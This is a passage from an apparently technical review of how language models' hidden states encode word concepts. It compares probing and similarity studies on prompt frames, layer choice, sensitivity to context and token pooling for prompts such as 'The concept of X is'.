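*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests, which covered 9,966 English words, 58 properties and ten models. Most of the properties come from psychological experiments and surveys. The properties include frequency, concreteness, valence (how positive or negative a word feels), how strongly people experience the thing by touch or smell, and how quickly people recognise the word. Five of the models were decoder-only, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and five were encoders (models such as BERT, in which a token can also attend to the tokens after it).

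Tikhomirova and Wulff obtained a vector for each word in three ways. They ran the word on its own, put it into the question "What is the meaning of the word X?", and averaged its vectors over 50 web sentences that contained it. All three methods took the vectors from the word's own tokens. The second method resembles "The concept of X is", but in a decoder-only model, a vector taken at X can reflect only the text up to and including X. Their results therefore may not hold for a vector taken at "is".

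For each property, model, layer and method, they trained a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. They scored it by $R^2$, the share of the variance in the ratings of held-out words that the predictions explain. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means worse than that. Their main measure is selectivity, the score that remains after they subtract that of a control probe trained on shuffled ratings:

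$$R^2_{\text{sel}} = R^2_{\text{obs}} - R^2_{\text{rand}}$$

A hidden state in these models can have over 5,000 numbers, and each run used only 4,000 words, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training words. Control probes, trained on shuffled ratings, had $R^2$ values between −0.58 and −0.01 on held-out words. Selectivity is the raw $R^2$ minus the control's, so a negative control score makes it larger than the raw score. For example, a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.40 and a control of −0.20 has a selectivity of 0.60. Selectivity is therefore not a share of variance, and a method can gain selectivity merely because its control probe does worse. When comparing methods, it helps to check that the raw scores rank them in the same order.

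Giving the word some context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and median raw $R^2$ by 0.106, with gains for all 58 properties. Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that a linear probe can read these properties more easily once the model has processed the word in context. In decoder-only models, the word's position may also contribute to the gain. A word on its own is at or near the start of the text, where models tend to put surplus attention and hidden states can be unusual. But encoders also gained from context, so position is probably not the whole explanation.

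Averaging over 50 sentences gave only slightly higher selectivity than the single frame, so Tikhomirova and Wulff recommend the frame for large studies because it needs one run per word instead of 50. This result supports using fixed frames in general, at least when the researcher takes the representation from the word itself and trains a probe.

Shuffling can't show which of several correlated properties a probe relies on, and many of the 58 properties are correlated. For example, frequent words tend to be familiar, and people tend to learn them early. If a probe for concreteness relies on age of acquisition, shuffling the concreteness ratings also destroys their relation to age of acquisition, so the control probe predicts poorly and selectivity stays high. To show that the hidden states contain information about concreteness specifically, one would have to use them to predict the part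 of the concreteness ratings that the other properties don't explain.

### The model's own answers

*From Associations to Activations* uses the model's behaviour in place of human ratings. The researchers gave 5,000 common English nouns to eight instruction-tuned models in two tasks from psychology. In the forced-choice task, the model was given a noun and a list of up to 16 others, and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 such trials, which together listed every other noun exactly once. In the free-association task, the model wrote five words associated with the noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per noun. The two tasks together took more than 17.5 million trials.

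Each noun thus has a profile, which records how often the model picked or wrote each word in response to it. (The researchers gave less weight to words that come up in response to almost everything.) Two nouns count as similar if their profiles are similar. RSA then shows how well these similarities match the cosine similarities between centred hidden states. Like Tikhomirova and Wulff, the researchers read the noun's own tokens. They did so in four contexts, with these correlations, averaged over layers and models:

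| Context of the noun | Match with forced choice | Match with free association |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 50 web sentences | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| "What is the meaning of the word X?" | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Instructions for the forced-choice task | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instructions for the free-association task | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The weak results for free association are probably due more to the task than to the hidden states. When a model can answer with any word, two related nouns often share few answers, which makes their profiles noisy and can lower the correlation.

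In the forced-choice column, hidden states from the free-association instructions matched the forced-choice answers as well as hidden states from the forced-choice instructions did. Those from the plain question about meaning did almost as well. A vector therefore doesn't have to come from the task that produced the answers to match them. The match varied by model, from 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions to 0.08 for Qwen2.5 7B with averaged sentences.

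A correlation of 0.46 still leaves a lot of room for disagreement about individual nouns. On average, a noun's five nearest neighbours according to the hidden states and its five nearest according to the forced-choice profiles had one noun in common. That is far above chance, which would give about one match per thousand lists for each position, but the overlap is small enough to call for caution in reading a list of nearest neighbours as the model's view of a concept.

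Language models also share much of the structure in their hidden states. The hidden-state similarities of the model under study correlated at 0.74 with the average of the other seven models' similarities, but at only 0.43 with its own forced-choice answers across the four contexts. In predictions for new nouns, two older sets of word vectors and the other models' hidden states together explained an average of 56.9% of the variance in each model's hidden-state similarities. Adding the model's own answers raised this to 58.7%. A match between a model's vectors and its answers may therefore largely reflect what any good language model learns about English nouns.

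The two studies disagree about averaging over sentences, which gave the best results for Tikhomirova and Wulff and the worst in *From Associations to Activations*. Both used the same question about meaning, sentences from the same web corpus and one of the same models, Phi-4. A plausible reason is that they compared the vectors differently. An average over fifty sentences about justice retains some information about courts, films and football, which a trained probe can learn to ignore but cosine similarity can't. *From Associations to Activations* similarly suggests that averaging mixes senses and topics and so dilutes the information about the word itself. Consistent with this, its averaged vectors also agreed less with every other measure, including other models' hidden states (0.57, against about 0.8 in the other contexts).

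Neither study tests this explanation directly, and they differ in other ways, such as their choice of words and use of human ratings. Even so, their disagreement is a reason to treat a linear probe's good score on one kind of vector as weak support for using cosine similarity on it.

### A last token that has to name the concept

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence about last tokens. The researchers gave models a reverse dictionary task. The prompt lists some descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, and ends with a new description and an arrow. For example, after "Earth's natural satellite" and an arrow, the model should write "moon". The researchers read the penultimate layer's hidden state at the final arrow. Most of their results come from the base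 version of Llama 3 70B, on 1,854 everyday objects.

The model named more objects correctly when the prompt contained more worked examples, getting 79.5% right with one example and 89.5% with 24. In a further test, the researchers included the description being tested earlier in the prompt, paired with a wrong answer such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong answer. As the researchers added correct examples for other objects, it gave the right word more often. With more examples, the pattern of similarities between the vectors also became closer to the pattern from 120 examples, with the correlation rising from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24.

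Xu and colleagues then compared the vectors with several kinds of human data:

- *Similarity ratings.* On SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity as opposed to mere association, the rank correlation was 0.776 with 72 examples. FastText, a standard set of word vectors in which each word has one fixed vector, reached 0.464.
- *Odd one out.* People saw pictures of three objects and chose the one that didn't belong. The vectors predicted 52.4% of these choices, against 43.5% for FastText and 33.3% for guessing. Because people disagree with each other, even a perfect method could reach only about 67.7%.
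- *Categories.* The researchers assigned each of 962 objects to the closest of 23 category averages, such as animals or food. This gave the category that people had chosen for 90.6% of the objects, compared with 77.9% for FastText.
- *Ratings on a scale.* For 52 combinations such as the size of animals or the danger they pose, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.817.

The last result uses a different prompt, which gives the model two example ratings at the extremes of the scale and asks it to rate another item. Those vectors therefore come from a point where the model is about to rate the concept rather than name it. The naming vectors also helped predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects, and were better at this than FastText. They fell short of human judgements mainly on colour and texture.

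These results show that last-token vectors can have a structure much like that of people's judgements. It is doubtful that the results carry over to "The concept of X is", because the arrow, unlike "is", has to be followed by the name of the concept. At the last layer, distances between vectors reflect differences in predicted continuations, and after the arrow the continuation is what the researcher is interested in. Two objects will tend to have similar vectors if the model assigns a fairly high probability to the name of one as the answer for the other. Much the same should hold at the penultimate layer, which is only one step earlier.

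After "The concept of justice is", the next word doesn't have to name justice, and the most likely next words suit almost any concept. Another difference is that the reverse-dictionary query doesn't contain the word "moon", so the model has to infer the concept from the description. With the concept prompt, the vector at "is" could hold little more than information copied from the word before it.

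The five baselines for the behavioural tests are word vectors and word-sense vectors from other systems. The result would be easier to interpret if the baselines also included the vectors that Llama itself stores for the names in its vocabulary and uses to predict them. If those vectors matched human judgements equally well, the result would be due to the model's vocabulary rather than to what it computes at the arrow.

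### The concept, or the answer to a question?

Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, report the highest correlation with human ratings for a last token. They prompted each model to rate a noun's concreteness from 1 to 5, and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to predict human concreteness ratings from the hidden state at the last token. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-OSS 20B. The models' own written ratings correlated with the human ratings at only 0.63 to 0.70.

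The high correlation may overstate how well the last token represents the concept. The prompt asks for concreteness, the same property that the network predicted, so the hidden state may contain an answer about concreteness and little else about the noun. Two findings suggest that it contains more than that. The network did much better than the models' stated answers, and the correlation was already high in the earliest layers, where a model is unlikely to have worked out an answer. The last token seems to pick up general information about the noun early on, and the network can derive concreteness from that information.

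A better test would be to ask about one property and probe for another. If a probe could read concreteness just as easily from a prompt about how pleasant the noun is, the hidden state would contain more than the requested answer. "The concept of X is" doesn't specify a property, so the probe can't just read back a requested answer, but the model may also be less likely to carry any given property to the last position.

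The position of the noun also matters. Ghosh and Jiang obtained correlations around 0.98 when the noun was the last word of the prompt and around 0.80 when several more tokens followed it. They chose the prompt with the highest correlation, in which at most a punctuation mark separates the noun from the position they read. In "The concept of X is", one word follows the noun, which is closer to the first case, but a frame with a longer ending could lose some of this information.

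The correlation of 0.98 may also be too high. The data contains 25,000 Wikipedia sentences but only 15,853 different nouns, so more than 9,000 entries repeat a noun. When the prompt leaves out the sentence, every repeat produces the same prompt and therefore the same vector. If copies of a noun ended up in both the training and the test data, the probe could have memorized the noun's rating. Ghosh and Jiang don't say that they kept copies together, and they report no control with shuffled ratings, which would be especially useful for a probe this flexible. The correlations were lower, at 0.82 to 0.92, when they added the sentence to the prompt, but some drop is expected because a noun's concreteness can change with its context.

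Another of their experiments is a better test of whether the last token holds something general. They used last-token vectors to compute a direction from abstract nouns to concrete ones. They then applied it, without further training, to hidden states at the noun itself, to separate literal uses ("the window was broken") from figurative ones ("a window of opportunity"). In layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, a literal use scored higher than a figurative one in about 95% of comparisons for idioms and 93% to 96% for metaphors. For metonymy, where "the church" may stand for its members, the figures were 60% and 86% on two datasets. So part of what the last token contains about concreteness is encoded in the same way at the noun, although the direction may also reflect other properties that tend to go with concreteness.

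### Choosing a layer

All these results depend on the layer, and the evidence is fairly clear that the last layer is a poor default for word-token vectors. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's experiments, the final layer never had the highest selectivity for any combination of property and model. In decoder-only models, less than 1% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. The exact choice of layer often mattered little, since vectors from words in context kept 80% to 90% of their peak selectivity over much of the network. But there were exceptions, such as Qwen3 32B, where selectivity peaked sharply in the middle layers.

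The best layer also depends on the property. The best layer for reading word frequency was earlier than the best layers for valence and concreteness. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing (2026)* studied Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models and found that it also depends on how difficult the distinction is. Linear probes could separate very abstract from very concrete words in shallow layers. For finer distinctions, accuracy rose quickly, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. Distinctions among abstract words were the hardest, so a study of justice, mercy and fairness should not rely on accuracy figures from a list that also includes concrete words.

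The best layer can depend heavily on the context, even when the words, model and measure stay the same. In *From Associations to Activations*, the match with forced-choice answers peaked at about 30% of the network's depth for the question about meaning and the two sets of task instructions, but at about 72% for averaged sentences. In a model with 32 layers, those depths correspond to about layers 10 and 23. A researcher who reuses the best layer from a study with a different context may therefore choose one far from the best layer for their own.

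Xu and colleagues got good results from the penultimate layer, which seems to contradict the advice to avoid late layers. The difference may come from what the model has to predict next. In "What is the meaning of the word X?", a question mark follows X whatever the word is, so a decoder-only model has little need for the meaning of X in its last layers at X. After the arrow, the next token depends entirely on the concept. "The concept of X is" probably falls in between, because the next word depends partly on X. If so, late layers should be less informative at "is" than at the arrow, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

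The safest course is to compute the results for every layer, choose a layer using some of the words, and report its score on the rest. Choosing and scoring on the same words favours whichever layer did well by chance, as it did with Robbani's attention heads.

### What a match with human judgements can show

Vectors will normally match human judgements only if they reflect how the model organises concepts and the model organises them as people do. When the match is poor, we can't tell which condition has failed. Colour and texture are an example. A model trained only on text may represent how things look differently from people, and a vector that accurately reflects this representation will disagree with human judgements. Comparing the vectors with the model's own answers avoids this problem, because the model doesn't have to organise concepts as people do.

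A good match can also have uninteresting causes. FastText vectors, which come from a simple method that learns which words tend to occur together, place 78% of everyday objects in the right category. A hidden state's improvement over such a baseline is more informative than its score alone.

Broad groups can inflate a correlation too. Ghosh and Jiang cite evidence that concreteness accounts for a substantial part of the alignment between people and language models. To see how this can happen, take five abstract and five concrete words, which form 20 pairs within the groups and 25 pairs across them. Suppose people rate every pair across groups 1 for similarity, and rate half of the pairs within groups 3 and the other half 5. Now suppose the vectors record only which group a word belongs to, so that every pair within a group has a cosine of 1 and every other pair has a cosine of 0. The share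 of variance in the ratings that the cosines explain is

$$r^2 = \frac{\frac{20}{45}\cdot\frac{25}{45}\cdot(4-1)^2}{\frac{20}{45}\cdot\frac{25}{45}\cdot(4-1)^2 + \frac{20}{45}\cdot 1} = \frac{2.22}{2.67} \approx 0.83$$

which gives a correlation of 0.91. These vectors can't tell whether justice is closer to fairness or to boredom, yet they would pass most tests of structure. Computing the correlation separately for abstract and concrete words would expose the problem, since the cosines within each group are all the same.

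Both *From Associations to Activations* and Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that a match with human judgements or the model's own answers doesn't show whether the model uses the vector. Xu and colleagues found that models whose concept vectors had a structure closer to that of Llama 3 70B also did better on tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But models with more parameters and training data tended to have the closer structure, and they usually do better on such tests anyway. Xu and colleagues also caution that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

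## What happens when only the frame changes

One can test how much a match with human judgements depends on the sentence by keeping the model and the concepts fixed, changing the words around each concept, and comparing the two sets of vectors.

In terms of the four-part decomposition, the overall mean and the concept part cancel when one subtracts a concept's vector in frame $g$ from its vector in frame $f$:

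$$h_{f,c} - h_{g,c} = (a_f - a_g) + (r_{f,c} - r_{g,c})$$

The first bracket is the same shift for every concept, and centring each frame's vectors separately removes it. The second is the change in the interaction, which differs from concept to concept and remains after centring. The shared shift alone would leave the concepts' positions relative to one another unchanged, but a large second bracket can rearrange them.

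### Six frames for the same words

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, made the broadest comparison of frames. They used 23 base models (models without chat training) from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their neutral frame was "Thinking of the following concept: X." Five others each stress one side of the concept:

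- *Category:* "Thinking of the conceptual category of X."
- *Perception:* "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of X."
- *Situation:* "Thinking of a typical situation involving X."
- *Feeling:* "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by X."
- *Knowledge:* "Thinking of general world knowledge about X."

These studies use the hidden state at the word itself, or the mean over its tokens, rather than the hidden state at the full stop that follows. Words after X can't affect the hidden states at X, so these results cover only part of what can change in a final-token vector.

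The quantity of interest is the displacement of a word $w$, its vector in one of the five frames $\tau$ minus its vector in the neutral frame $\tau_0$:

$$\phi(w, \tau) = r(w, \tau) - r(w, \tau_0)$$

Hu and colleagues tested whether a frame moves all words in the same way. They computed displacements for about 1,000 words at a quarter, half and three quarters of the network's depth. One of their tools was principal component analysis (PCA), whose first component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They report results for four models: Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. After they scaled all displacements to the same length, the first component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance. They conclude that no single vector can stand in for the effect of a frame.

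This finding concerns only how the displacements differ from one another, because PCA on a covariance matrix subtracts their average first. A frame could shift every word's vector by the same large step plus a small individual one, and the first component might still explain very little of the variance.

A second measure does say something about the common step. For each displacement, Hu and colleagues took the angle between it and the average direction. The mean squared angle was between 0.43 and 0.75 square radians, which corresponds to a typical angle of 38° to 50°. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions would be about 90° from any given one. If every displacement lay at exactly the typical angle, the average direction would account for a share of its squared length between

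$$\cos^2 50^\circ \approx 0.41 \quad \text{and} \quad \cos^2 38^\circ \approx 0.62$$

By this rough estimate, about half of the change a frame makes to a word's representation is a shift shared by all words. Centring removes that shift but leaves the other half, which differs from word to word.

The word-specific half is more than noise, because words that move alike in one model tend to move alike in another. Hu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the words and predicted how each would move in a target model by averaging the displacements of the remaining words in that model, giving more weight to words that moved in a similar way in Qwen2.5 7B. The predictions for Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B were clearly better than predictions with shuffled weights, even after they subtracted the average displacement. Since this interaction between word and frame recurs in separately trained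 models, it is part of how such models respond to the sentence, and a longer list of words won't average it away.

Hu and colleagues also argue that concepts are stable in one sense, because the relations among them remain consistent. They found that different models arrange the same words in much the same way when the frame is the same. For most pairs of models, centred kernel alignment, a relative of RSA that runs from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.7 through most of the network. Agreement was considerably lower when they jumbled the words in the frames. Because this compares models within a frame, it doesn't show that one model arranges the words similarly in two different frames, which is what matters to someone who has used only "The concept of X is".

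### Why abstract words are less predictable

Some words are more sensitive to the frame than others. Hu and colleagues compared each word's displacement with its concreteness, as rated by people, and its neighbourhood density. Neighbourhood density is the word's average similarity to other words in Word2Vec, an older set of word vectors. They chose words for which the two properties were almost uncorrelated. The table gives the range of rank correlations between displacement and each property across the four models and three depths.

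| Property of the word | Correlation with how far it moves | Correlation with how much its direction departs from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | −0.13 to 0.22 | −0.41 to −0.21 |
| Density of its neighbourhood | −0.32 to −0.22 | −0.23 to −0.10 |

Abstract words move in more varied directions than concrete ones. They moved slightly further at a quarter of the model's depth and slightly less far at three quarters. Words in dense neighbourhoods move less at every depth.

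The result for direction matters more to anyone who centres the vectors, because the average step fits concrete words better and subtracting it tends to leave a larger error in the vectors of abstract words. But all these correlations are modest. A correlation of −0.41 accounts for 17% of the variance in the ranks and one of −0.21 for 4%, which means that many abstract words must follow the average closely and many concrete words must depart from it.

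One possible reason comes from psychology, where experiments suggest that people rely more on context to interpret abstract words. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) looked for a similar effect in the attention weights of language models. Attention from abstract words was spread a little more widely over the context than attention from concrete ones. In the larger of its text-only models, the correlation between concreteness and this spread averaged −0.12 over the layers. That is about 1% of the variance, too little to explain much of the difference.

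Changes of sense are another likely reason. Ghosh and Jiang tested this with 500 pairs of sentences that use the same noun literally and figuratively, such as a roof damaged by a storm and a roof on employees' salaries. From the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B to the last, their network predicted a higher concreteness for literal uses than people gave the noun on its own, and a lower one for figurative uses. The contrast was weaker for verbs.

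This kind of instability is appropriate, because a roof on salaries is not a physical roof, and a hidden state that stayed the same in both sentences would represent the word's meaning less accurately. But it is a problem for a researcher who wants a single vector for "roof", because the choice of frame partly determines which sense the vector describes. "The concept of X is" provides very little context to indicate which sense is meant.

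An informal forum experiment on Gemma 3 270M compared five frames, including "Limestone is" and "The concept of limestone", and also found more stability for concrete words than for abstract ones. In at least four of the frames, 57 features (patterns that a separate network extracts from the hidden states) favoured concrete words and 18 favoured abstract ones. The experiment adds little evidence because it used ten words of each kind and one very small model, was not peer reviewed, and appears under a moderation notice about text written with a language model.

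### Changing only the format

A milder test keeps the sentences about the concept the same and changes only how the prompt presents them. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Stories to Features* for 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite, such as comforting and tormenting. Two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. The vector for a pair is the average hidden state over the stories for the concept minus the average over the stories for its opposite. Each average includes all the tokens in a story after the first 50, so it is a form of mean pooling.

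The researchers ran the same stories through the models in five formats: alone, after a line that named both concepts and the genre, as a user's message, as the assistant's reply to a bare request for a story, and as the assistant's reply to a detailed request that named both concepts. They then measured the cosine between the vectors for the same pair in two formats.

Averaged over all 1,036 pairs, the cosines ranged from about 0.90 to 0.98 (angles of about 26° to 11°) across Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The lowest values compare the story alone with the reply to a detailed request. This comparison changes the model version as well as the format, since the story's vector comes from the base model and the reply's vector from the chat model. Some of the difference may therefore be due to chat training.

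These vectors are far more stable than the ones in Noël's experiment, where two pairs of wordings for the same concept gave a cosine of 0.37. This is probably because Noël changed the text that expressed the concept, while the stories here stayed the same. A change of format is also much smaller than the change from "Thinking of a typical situation involving X" to "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by X".

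The concepts that changed most were largely the same in all three families. They tended to concern how someone reasons or presents an answer, such as verbosity versus terseness, or working backward from a goal versus working forward. Emotional, moral and physical contrasts changed least. When only the format varied in Llama 3.1 8B, the agreement between formats was 0.894 for verbosity versus terseness and 0.967 for comforting versus tormenting.

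Scherbakov and colleagues suggest that a new format changes the register of the text, and that directions for register rotate with it. But formality versus casualness, a very clear contrast of register, is among their six most stable pairs, which fits this explanation poorly. A simpler possibility is that chat formats affect concepts related to giving answers. This also fits the list of sensitive concepts, but nobody has tested it separately.

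Stability across formats also depends on having many stories. Two vectors for the same pair, computed from different stories, had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 with eight stories for each side and above 0.99 with 500. A fixed frame hides this variation because its one vector for justice comes from just one of the many sentences that could introduce the concept.

### Is there a common shift?

Scherbakov and colleagues describe the effect of changing the format as "a single shared shift rather than concept-specific noise". They found that the top ten principal components account for 71% to 75% of the change in the 1,036 vectors, whereas ten components would account for well under 1% if the changes were random. Hu and colleagues report that the first component explains at most 15% and that no single direction dominates. The two studies' figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily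 contradict each other.

One difference is that one study gives a figure for the first component alone, and the other gives a total for the first ten. If ten components account for 71%, they average about 7% each, and the first must account for at least that much. A first component of 7% to 15% is therefore compatible with a total of 71% to 75% for the first ten. We can't say which set of changes has the simpler structure without knowing the ten-component total in the first study or the first component's share in the second.

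The two studies also use different vectors. In the story study, each vector is the difference between two averages from the same format. Anything the format adds to every hidden state cancels, so the shared shift in this study can't be the common step $a_f - a_g$ and must be part of the interaction. A format seems to turn many concept directions within the same small set of dimensions, and centring hidden states would not undo this. In the other study, the displacements contain the common step, but PCA removes it. The main figure in each study therefore leaves out the simplest form of common shift. The best evidence for that shift is the angle of 38° to 50°.

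Frames about feelings and about categories direct the model towards different facts about a word, and which facts matter depends on the word. A chat wrapper, by contrast, has no particular connection to most concepts, so it is less surprising that its effects lie in a few dimensions.

Scherbakov and colleagues give a further reason for speaking of a shared shift. When they compared how the same concept's vector changed under two changes of format, the two changes had a cosine of 0.47 to 0.59. This may be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a concept's vectors in formats A, B and C are a common vector plus deviations $e_A$, $e_B$ and $e_C$ that are equally long and entirely unrelated. The changes from A to B and from A to C then have a cosine of

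$$\frac{(e_B - e_A)\cdot(e_C - e_A)}{\lVert e_B - e_A \rVert \, \lVert e_C - e_A \rVert} = \frac{\lVert e_A \rVert^2}{2\lVert e_A \rVert^2} = 0.5$$

because both start from the same deviation. If the two changes of format shared a starting point, a value near 0.5 is what unrelated deviations would produce. The result for the top ten components doesn't have this problem.

### A frame that asks about one attribute

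The studies so far describe only how vectors move. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) measures how that movement changes the similarities between them. It also reads the last token of the prompt, so in that respect it is the closest of these studies to "The concept of X is". It covers three language models and three models that also take images.

To separate two attributes, the researchers used 1,920 short stories that combined eight topics with eight emotions in equal numbers. The model saw each story once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" The researchers then used RSA to compare the similarities between hidden states with a table in which stories count as similar if they share an emotion. For 1,000 photographs, the two questions were whether the picture contained people and how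 many, and the table recorded differences in the number of people.

The question made the similarities between vectors follow the requested attribute more closely. When the prompt requested the number of people, photographs with similar numbers of people had similar vectors. This gradation was missing with the yes-or-no question. Across the models and datasets, the similarities matched the requested attribute more closely in deeper layers, and in the top layers the match was clearly closer than when the prompt requested the other attribute.

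The size of the change also grew with depth. The distance between a stimulus's hidden states under two prompts was about 1% to 10% of a typical vector's length in early layers and roughly 30% to 100% at the top. Ghosh and Jiang saw a related pattern with single nouns. When their prompt included a sentence, predictions of concreteness agreed best with the isolated noun's ratings in early layers and less well later, but without a sentence the agreement stayed high throughout. Late layers are therefore a riskier choice for a researcher who wants vectors that depend less on the frame, although very early layers at "is" may contain little about X.

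Cheng and Kriegeskorte then asked what sort of transformation turns the hidden states under one prompt into those under another. They fitted a series of increasingly flexible maps and tested them on stimuli that they had held back:

1. a shift that is the same for every stimulus
2. a shift with a rotation and uniform scaling
3. the same, but with a separate stretch for each axis after the rotation
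4. an affine map, which can be any linear transformation plus a shift
5. a small neural network.

The plain shift explained the largest share of the change, but it leaves every distance the same, so it can't turn an arrangement by topic into an arrangement by emotion. The second map preserves the order of the distances, so it can't either. The affine map was the first to come close to reproducing the new arrangement, and the neural network improved on it only a little. The rearrangement therefore comes from the smaller part of the change that the shift doesn't explain.

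Their interventions show the same division. In one test, the model saw a photograph and the question "What is the capital of France?", and the researchers replaced the last token's hidden state in one layer with the output of a map towards "How many people are in this image?" With the plain shift, LLaVA-OneVision 7B answered "two" instead of "Paris", whether the photograph showed no people or five. With the more flexible maps, it answered zero and five respectively. The plain shift was enough to make the model give a number, but only the more flexible maps made it give the right one.

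A small example shows how stretching can change which concepts look similar without destroying any information. Suppose centred vectors have two coordinates, one for concreteness and one for pleasantness, and take four words: kindness at (−1, 1), flower at (1, 1), cruelty at (−1, −1) and wound at (1, −1). A frame about feelings triples the second coordinate. Kindness is now at (−1, 3), flower at (1, 3) and cruelty at (−1, −3), so

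$$\cos(\text{kindness}, \text{flower}) = \frac{-1 + 9}{10} = 0.8, \qquad \cos(\text{kindness}, \text{cruelty}) = \frac{1 - 9}{10} = -0.8$$

A frame about the senses triples the first coordinate instead, and the two values swap. Kindness is closest to flower in one frame and to cruelty in the other. Centring doesn't change this, because the four vectors already average to zero in both frames. One linear probe can still separate pleasant from unpleasant words in both frames, and another can separate concrete from abstract words. Only a probe that predicts the exact degree of pleasantness would give wrong answers when the frame changes.

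The exact wording seems to matter less than what the prompt asks. Cheng and Kriegeskorte wrote three paraphrases of the question about emotion and fitted maps to the hidden states under each. In Llama 3 8B, these maps predicted the hidden states under the original question almost as well as a map fitted to that question, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, with a question about artistic style, this held mainly in deeper layers. By analogy, "The notion of justice is" should give a similar arrangement to "The concept of justice is", while "The history of justice is" may not.

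Correcting for the frame with a fixed map is less promising. Maps from one collection of texts still explained a good deal of the change in another, but they fit less well, and the drop was largest when maps from the emotional stories were applied to passages in different writing styles. A correction that works for a list of animals may therefore fail for a list of virtues. The problem isn't confined to concepts, since function vectors, which represent a task, also differ with the format of the prompt.

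"The concept of X is" probably has a milder effect than these questions, because it doesn't ask for a particular attribute, and the stories and photographs were designed to vary along the attributes the questions asked about. But it still leads towards definitions and judgements, and it may exaggerate differences in whichever attributes help to predict how those begin.

### Which comparisons to trust

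Comparisons between broad groups are the safest when the frame changes. A classifier can still work when vectors move a good deal within each group, as long as the groups stay on opposite sides of a boundary. Scherbakov and colleagues compared vectors from stories by two language models. Vectors from the two sets of stories had a median cosine of only about 0.87, well below the 0.99 for random halves of the same size. Even so, a vector from one model's stories ranked the other model's stories about the concept above those about its opposite more than 99% of the time. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that concept directions in models for controlling robots remain stable when the sentence templates change. So if vectors from "The concept of X is" separate concrete words from abstract ones, that result will probably hold in other sensible frames.

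Correlations over a whole list of concepts may also hold up fairly well. In *From Associations to Activations*, three very different prompts matched the models' forced choices almost equally well. But frames with similar totals can make different errors. Two frames might each get half of the relations right but differ in which ones.

Nearest neighbours and small differences in cosine are the least reliable results, since a modest stretch can reverse them. A claim that a model places justice closer to fairness than to mercy therefore needs support from frames that emphasise different things. Comparing a vector for justice from one frame with a vector for mercy from another is even less reliable, because the shift that the change of frame gives all the vectors may be larger than the difference between the concepts. A researcher making that comparison would at least have to centre each frame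 separately, using the same list of words for both.

Relying on one frame is riskiest for abstract words with few close neighbours and for words with several senses. When the frame changes, abstract words depart more from the average step, and words in sparse neighbourhoods move further. This is a drawback for "The concept of X is", which otherwise suits abstract words best. Concepts about style or reasoning, such as verbosity, need similar care if the study also changes the chat format.

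A direct test on a particular list of words would take little effort. One could run the words through "The concept of X is" and a frame with a different emphasis, such as "A typical example of X is", centre each set of final-token vectors, and compute the similarities between words within each set. One could then correlate the two sets of similarities, separately for abstract and concrete words. Nobody appears to have published this test for the concept frame.

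## Which token to read, and whether to average over tokens

A researcher who uses the prompt "The concept of justice is" still has to choose which vector to read. From one run of the model, they can take the word-token vector at "justice", the final-token vector at "is", or the mean over all five tokens. If the model continues the sentence, they can also take the mean over the tokens it generates.

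The mean activation over the prompt's tokens is not the activation at any position, so the model never computes with it. Averaging over the continuation instead represents a short text about justice, and that text may contain mistakes.

Most comparisons of these readings come from research on text embeddings, the vectors that programs such as search engines use to compare texts. Those texts are usually much longer than a five-token concept prompt, and the researchers want a vector that does well on a task, whether or not it shows how the model represents anything. Some of their results may therefore not apply to concept prompts.

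### What the average over a short prompt contains

In "The concept of justice is", three of the five tokens come before the concept, and their hidden states are the same for every concept. Let $S$ be the sum of those three hidden states, $w_c$ the word-token vector and $f_c$ the final-token vector for concept $c$. The mean over the prompt is

$$m_c = \frac{S + w_c + f_c}{5}$$

Centring removes $S$, which leaves

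$$m_c - \bar{m} = \frac{(w_c - \bar{w}) + (f_c - \bar{f})}{5}$$

Cosine similarity ignores the factor of 5, so for one-token concepts the centred mean gives the same similarities as the sum of the centred word-token and final-token vectors. Averaging adds no information about justice beyond what those two vectors contain, and whichever varies more between concepts dominates the result. Before the first layer, the vector at "is" doesn't depend on the concept, so the centred mean is a scaled copy of the word's centred starting embedding. In later layers, the balance between the two vectors depends on how much information about the concept has reached "is".

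Without centring, three fifths of the vectors in the average are identical across prompts. A special start token makes this worse, because in many models its hidden state has a far larger norm than the others in the middle layers. If the average includes this token, the means for almost any two prompts can have a cosine close to 1.

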